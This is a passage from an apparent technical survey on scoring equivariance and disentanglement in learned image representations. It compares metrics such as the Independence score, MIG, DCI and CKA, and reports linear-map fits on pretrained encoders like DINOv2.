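3. Choose a whole-number frequency ω, and rotate each projected code backwards by ω times its known angle.
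4. If the code is equivariant at this frequency and separate from the other factors, the results all coincide. Measure their average squared distance from their mean.
5. Repeat for other frequencies, for example from −10 to 10, and keep the smallest result.
6. Do the same for every factor, and average the results.

The uneven four-turn code scores 0.0003 at frequency 1 and over 0.999 at frequencies 0, 2 and 3. On the 5 by 5 grid, the clock hands score 0 and the sum-and-difference code scores 1. The latter scores 1 because, even after undoing the column shifts, its hands point in different directions for different rows, and their mean is zero.

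An earlier version of the score appeared in Pérez Rey, Tonnaer and colleagues (2020), *A Metric for Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, though the printed formula for its first step swaps the averages for the two factors. They tested the score on an exact clock-hand code and got almost zero, even after a random linear change of coordinates. Such a change turns the circles into ellipses, so the score has to use a measure of length under which they are circles again. The formal definition does this and also rescales each subspace to the same overall size. The formulas for the practical version in 2022 leave out that rescaling, which may explain why some of the scores in the section on training were above 1.

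Tonnaer and colleagues describe the practical score as an upper bound. The definition uses the best of all linearly disentangled actions, while the procedure tries only one plane per factor and a limited range of frequencies. A bad score may therefore mean only that the search missed a good action. A good score can also be misleading in a large latent space, because the procedure ignores everything outside the chosen planes.

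### The Independence score

Painter and colleagues compare the directions in which different factors move a code. Let z be a code, z_a the code after action a, and u_a the vector z − z_a scaled to length 1. With s factors,

Independence = 1 − (1/(s(s − 1))) Σ max |u_a · u_b|,

where the sum runs over ordered pairs of different factors, and the maximum over actions a from one and b from the other. The score is 1 if different factors always move the code at right angles. The original formula divides by s! instead of s(s − 1). The two agree for two or three factors, but with six factors s! would keep every score above 0.95.

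The result depends on which actions the test includes. For the sum-and-difference code, m steps right and n steps up give |u_a · u_b| = |sin 36m° sin 36n°|. Testing only single steps gives a score of 0.65, which could be mistaken for partial disentanglement. The score falls to 0.10 when the test includes all the shifts.

The score can also be low for a disentangled code, because the definition doesn't require the subspaces to be at right angles. In the last section's example of slanted subspaces, one action moves the code along (1, 0) and the other along (1, 1). This code is linearly disentangled but scores only 0.29. The four-image test gives zero for it, because a linear change of coordinates doesn't affect that test.

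### Scores that look at single coordinates

Older disentanglement scores examine the latent coordinates one at a time. Two of them, the mutual information gap (MIG) and the separated attribute predictability score (SAP), reward a code for putting each factor in a single coordinate. For a factor v, MIG is

(I(z₁; v) − I(z₂; v)) / H(v),

averaged over the factors. Here H(v) is the information needed to specify v, I is the information that a coordinate gives about it, and z₁ and z₂ are the two most informative coordinates. SAP uses the same kind of gap, but measures how well each coordinate predicts the factor.

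Codes in which a cyclic factor transforms linearly score badly on both metrics. If an object has four poses, at exactly 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the cosine takes the values 1, 0, −1 and 0 and supplies 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the pose. The sine also supplies 1.5 bits, so the gap between them, which MIG measures, is zero. A code that numbers the poses 0 to 3 gets the maximum MIG of 1, even though no matrix can carry out a turn on it.

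Two other scores ask whether each coordinate serves only one factor, and they allow a factor to use several coordinates. DCI disentanglement trains a model to predict the factors from the code and checks how each coordinate's importance is divided among them. Modularity does a similar check with mutual information. Painter and colleagues compared Forward-VAE, whose latent action was close to exact rotations, with two models trained on single images:

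| Score | Forward-VAE | β-VAE | Ordinary VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Modularity | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| SAP | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| MIG | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Forward-VAE had the best scores on the first three measures and the lowest MIG of all seven models tested. Dang-Nhu and colleagues saw the same pattern on their data. Every method that learned from transitions had low MIG and SAP scores, except in the world with two objects, where swapping the objects needs only one latent dimension.

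DCI and modularity would both give lower scores to subspaces that aren't aligned with the coordinate axes, because they evaluate one coordinate at a time. They also don't measure whether the code respects the group's action. An encoder that numbers the five columns in a random order in one coordinate and the five rows in a random order in another scores perfectly on both, even though no simple rule gives the code after a shift.

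### Fitting a map to any encoder

Most vision encoders were not trained for equivariance and have no latent operator to test. The usual solution is to fit one. Lenc and Vedaldi took images x and their transformed copies g·x, and chose the matrix A and vector b that minimised

(1/n) Σ loss(f(g·x), Af(x) + b) + λ penalty(A).

In their test on HOG features, the map had about a million coefficients to fit from only 1,000 training images, and ordinary least squares overfitted badly. Penalising large coefficients helped, and allowing only a few non-zero coefficients in each row worked better still, because the true map was close to a permutation. For deep networks, they also tried another loss. They inserted the map between two layers to compensate for the transformation and measured how well the rest of the network could still classify the image.

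*Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) distinguishes between two tests: predicting the code of the transformed input, and predicting the transformation given the codes before and after it. An encoder can do well on one and badly on the other. If it is perfectly invariant, the transformed code is trivial to predict because it equals the original, but the two codes contain no information about the transformation. If turning a mug exposes a hidden crack, the two codes may be enough to predict the angle of the turn, even though the first code isn't enough to predict the crack in the second.

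The main danger is a map that is too flexible. Every injective encoder has an exact latent action, so a powerful enough network can make almost any code appear equivariant. Schlesinger and colleagues illustrate this with all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels. They measured the mutual information between paired outputs, which is highest when some rule, however complicated, turns each output into its partner. With no filter applied, every image was distinct, and the true pairs and randomly shuffled pairs both shared the maximum of 16 bits.

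A map that is too simple can make an equivariant encoder look non-equivariant. When Schlesinger and colleagues added squared features to an exactly equivariant code, the best affine map had a relative error of about 0.7 because no matrix could reproduce the new latent action.

Several controls make a fitted map more convincing:

- Use one simple map for all inputs, and test it on objects that played no part in the fit.
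- Compare it with leaving the code unchanged, and with always predicting the average code.
- Shuffle the pairs and fit again. If the score stays high, the map is fitting noise.
- Repeat the test on the same network with random weights, and on raw pixels.
- Apply the one-step map twice, and compare the result with the real code after two steps.

A linear map can shift or rotate raw pixels very well. A high score on raw pixels therefore shows that the transformation was easy, and a trained encoder with the same score is no better than raw pixels on this measure.

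### Measurements on pretrained encoders

The most detailed recent test is by Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*. They rendered seven scanned objects, such as a rabbit and a dragon, and moved them in random sequences of up to 20 steps. The encoders were frozen. For each of six basic moves, the researchers fitted one linear map on single steps, then applied the maps in sequence and compared the result with the real code. The table gives the squared error as a share of the variance of the codes, so 100% is no better than predicting the average:

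| Moves | ViT, 5 steps | ViT, 20 steps | DINOv2, 5 steps | DINOv2, 20 steps | ResNet-50, 5 steps | ResNet-50, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 6% | 15% | 9% | 19% | 3% | 9% |
| Shifts and rotations in the image plane | 34% | 45% | 22% | 34% | 22% | 31% |
| Rotations in space | 75% | 88% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 84% |

Larger networks did little better. The version of DINOv2 with 1.1 billion parameters had errors of 55% and 71% for rotations in space, compared with 60% and 75% for the 86-million-parameter version in the table.

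The codes therefore support linear shifts fairly well and linear rotations in space badly. Lyu and colleagues blame the structure of the rotation group, which can't be broken down into commuting steps. Their own single-step fits for DINOv2 point to another cause:

| Transformation | R², any linear map | R², orthogonal map |
|---|---|---|
| Shift sideways by 10 pixels | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Diagonal shift by 30 pixels | 0.71 | −0.06 |
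| Rotation in the image plane by 30° | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Rotation out of the plane by 30° | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Rotation out of the plane by 90° | 0.27 | −0.25 |

Even a single turn out of the plane was hard to predict, although turns about one axis commute. Newly visible surfaces are therefore a likelier explanation for much of the error than rotations that don't commute. The fits may also overstate the error. Each fit used about 2,400 pairs to estimate a map between 768-dimensional codes. With that many pairs and normally distributed codes, ordinary least squares would have nearly 50% more error on new pairs than the best possible map.

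The diagonal shift shows that a negative orthogonal score isn't strong evidence that no linear operator exists, though Lyu and colleagues treat it as such. An orthogonal map can't shrink its predictions when they are uncertain. If the old and new codes have correlation r in every direction, the best linear map scores r², while an orthogonal one scores 2r − 1, which is negative for any r below 0.5.

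The test sequences use the same objects and views as the training steps, so they do not test generalization to new objects. Objects may also partly leave the frame during shifts, so the shifts are not an exact group action on the images. For rotations, the researchers checked that no two orientations gave the same picture.

*What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2 without fitting a latent map. The researchers encoded a transformed photograph and applied the reverse transformation to the resulting grid of features. A linear classifier trained on ordinary photographs then labelled the object at each location. The overlap between its labels and the correct ones was 0.762 for untransformed photographs and 0.760 after a shift with wraparound, but 0.476 after a vertical flip and 0.456 after a quarter turn. The two low scores rule out a latent action that only moves features around the grid when the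 photograph is flipped or turned. The features at each location might also change in a predictable way, which the test would count as an error.

Similarity between codes is even harder to interpret. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) measured the cosine between the codes of an image and its rotated copy for four encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2. The cosine fell as the angle grew, most steeply for DINOv2. This drop shows that the codes are not invariant, but it doesn't show whether they are equivariant, because the cosine can also fall for a perfectly equivariant code. If a code turns with the image like a clock hand, for example, the cosine is 0 after a quarter turn and −1 after a half turn.

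### Tests without a latent map

Another approach is to look for a consequence of equivariance that doesn't depend on knowing ρ. If ρ(g) is orthogonal, it preserves all the dot products between codes. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses this fact. Let K be the table of dot products between the codes of n images, after subtracting the average code, and let K′ be the same table for the transformed images. Then

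CKA = Σ K_ij K′_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ K′_ij²).

An equivariant encoder with an orthogonal latent action has K′ = K and a CKA of exactly 1. (The first section's error scores for networks on clouds of points were values of 1 − CKA.)

CKA's advantage is that it can detect latent actions a designer might not think of. *SEIS*, for example, compares how features vary across the image grid before and after a transformation. In an image classifier, it measured high equivariance in the early layers (about 0.95), which fell with depth while invariance rose from 0.11 to 0.34. But Schlesinger and colleagues showed that SEIS fails when a rotation also mixes the features at each location. It then scores the information as destroyed, even if the network is exactly equivariant.

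Interpolation errors in the rotated images can affect CKA, so Schlesinger and colleagues also computed 1 − CKA on the raw pixels as a baseline. At angles such as 22.5°, it was about 0.0001 for the pixels and about 0.0004 for a network designed to be equivariant at those angles, and both discrepancies disappeared on finer grids.

CKA can also miss large errors. In one test, Schlesinger and colleagues could measure the equivariance error directly because they knew the correct latent action. Discarding part of the feature grid raised the error from 13% to 22% of the code's length, while CKA stayed at 0.999. Shuffled pairs gave a CKA of 0.07, so the high value was not due to chance. CKA stayed high because the discarding changed every code a little but left the similarities between codes almost intact. Measuring the error directly is therefore better when the latent action is known.
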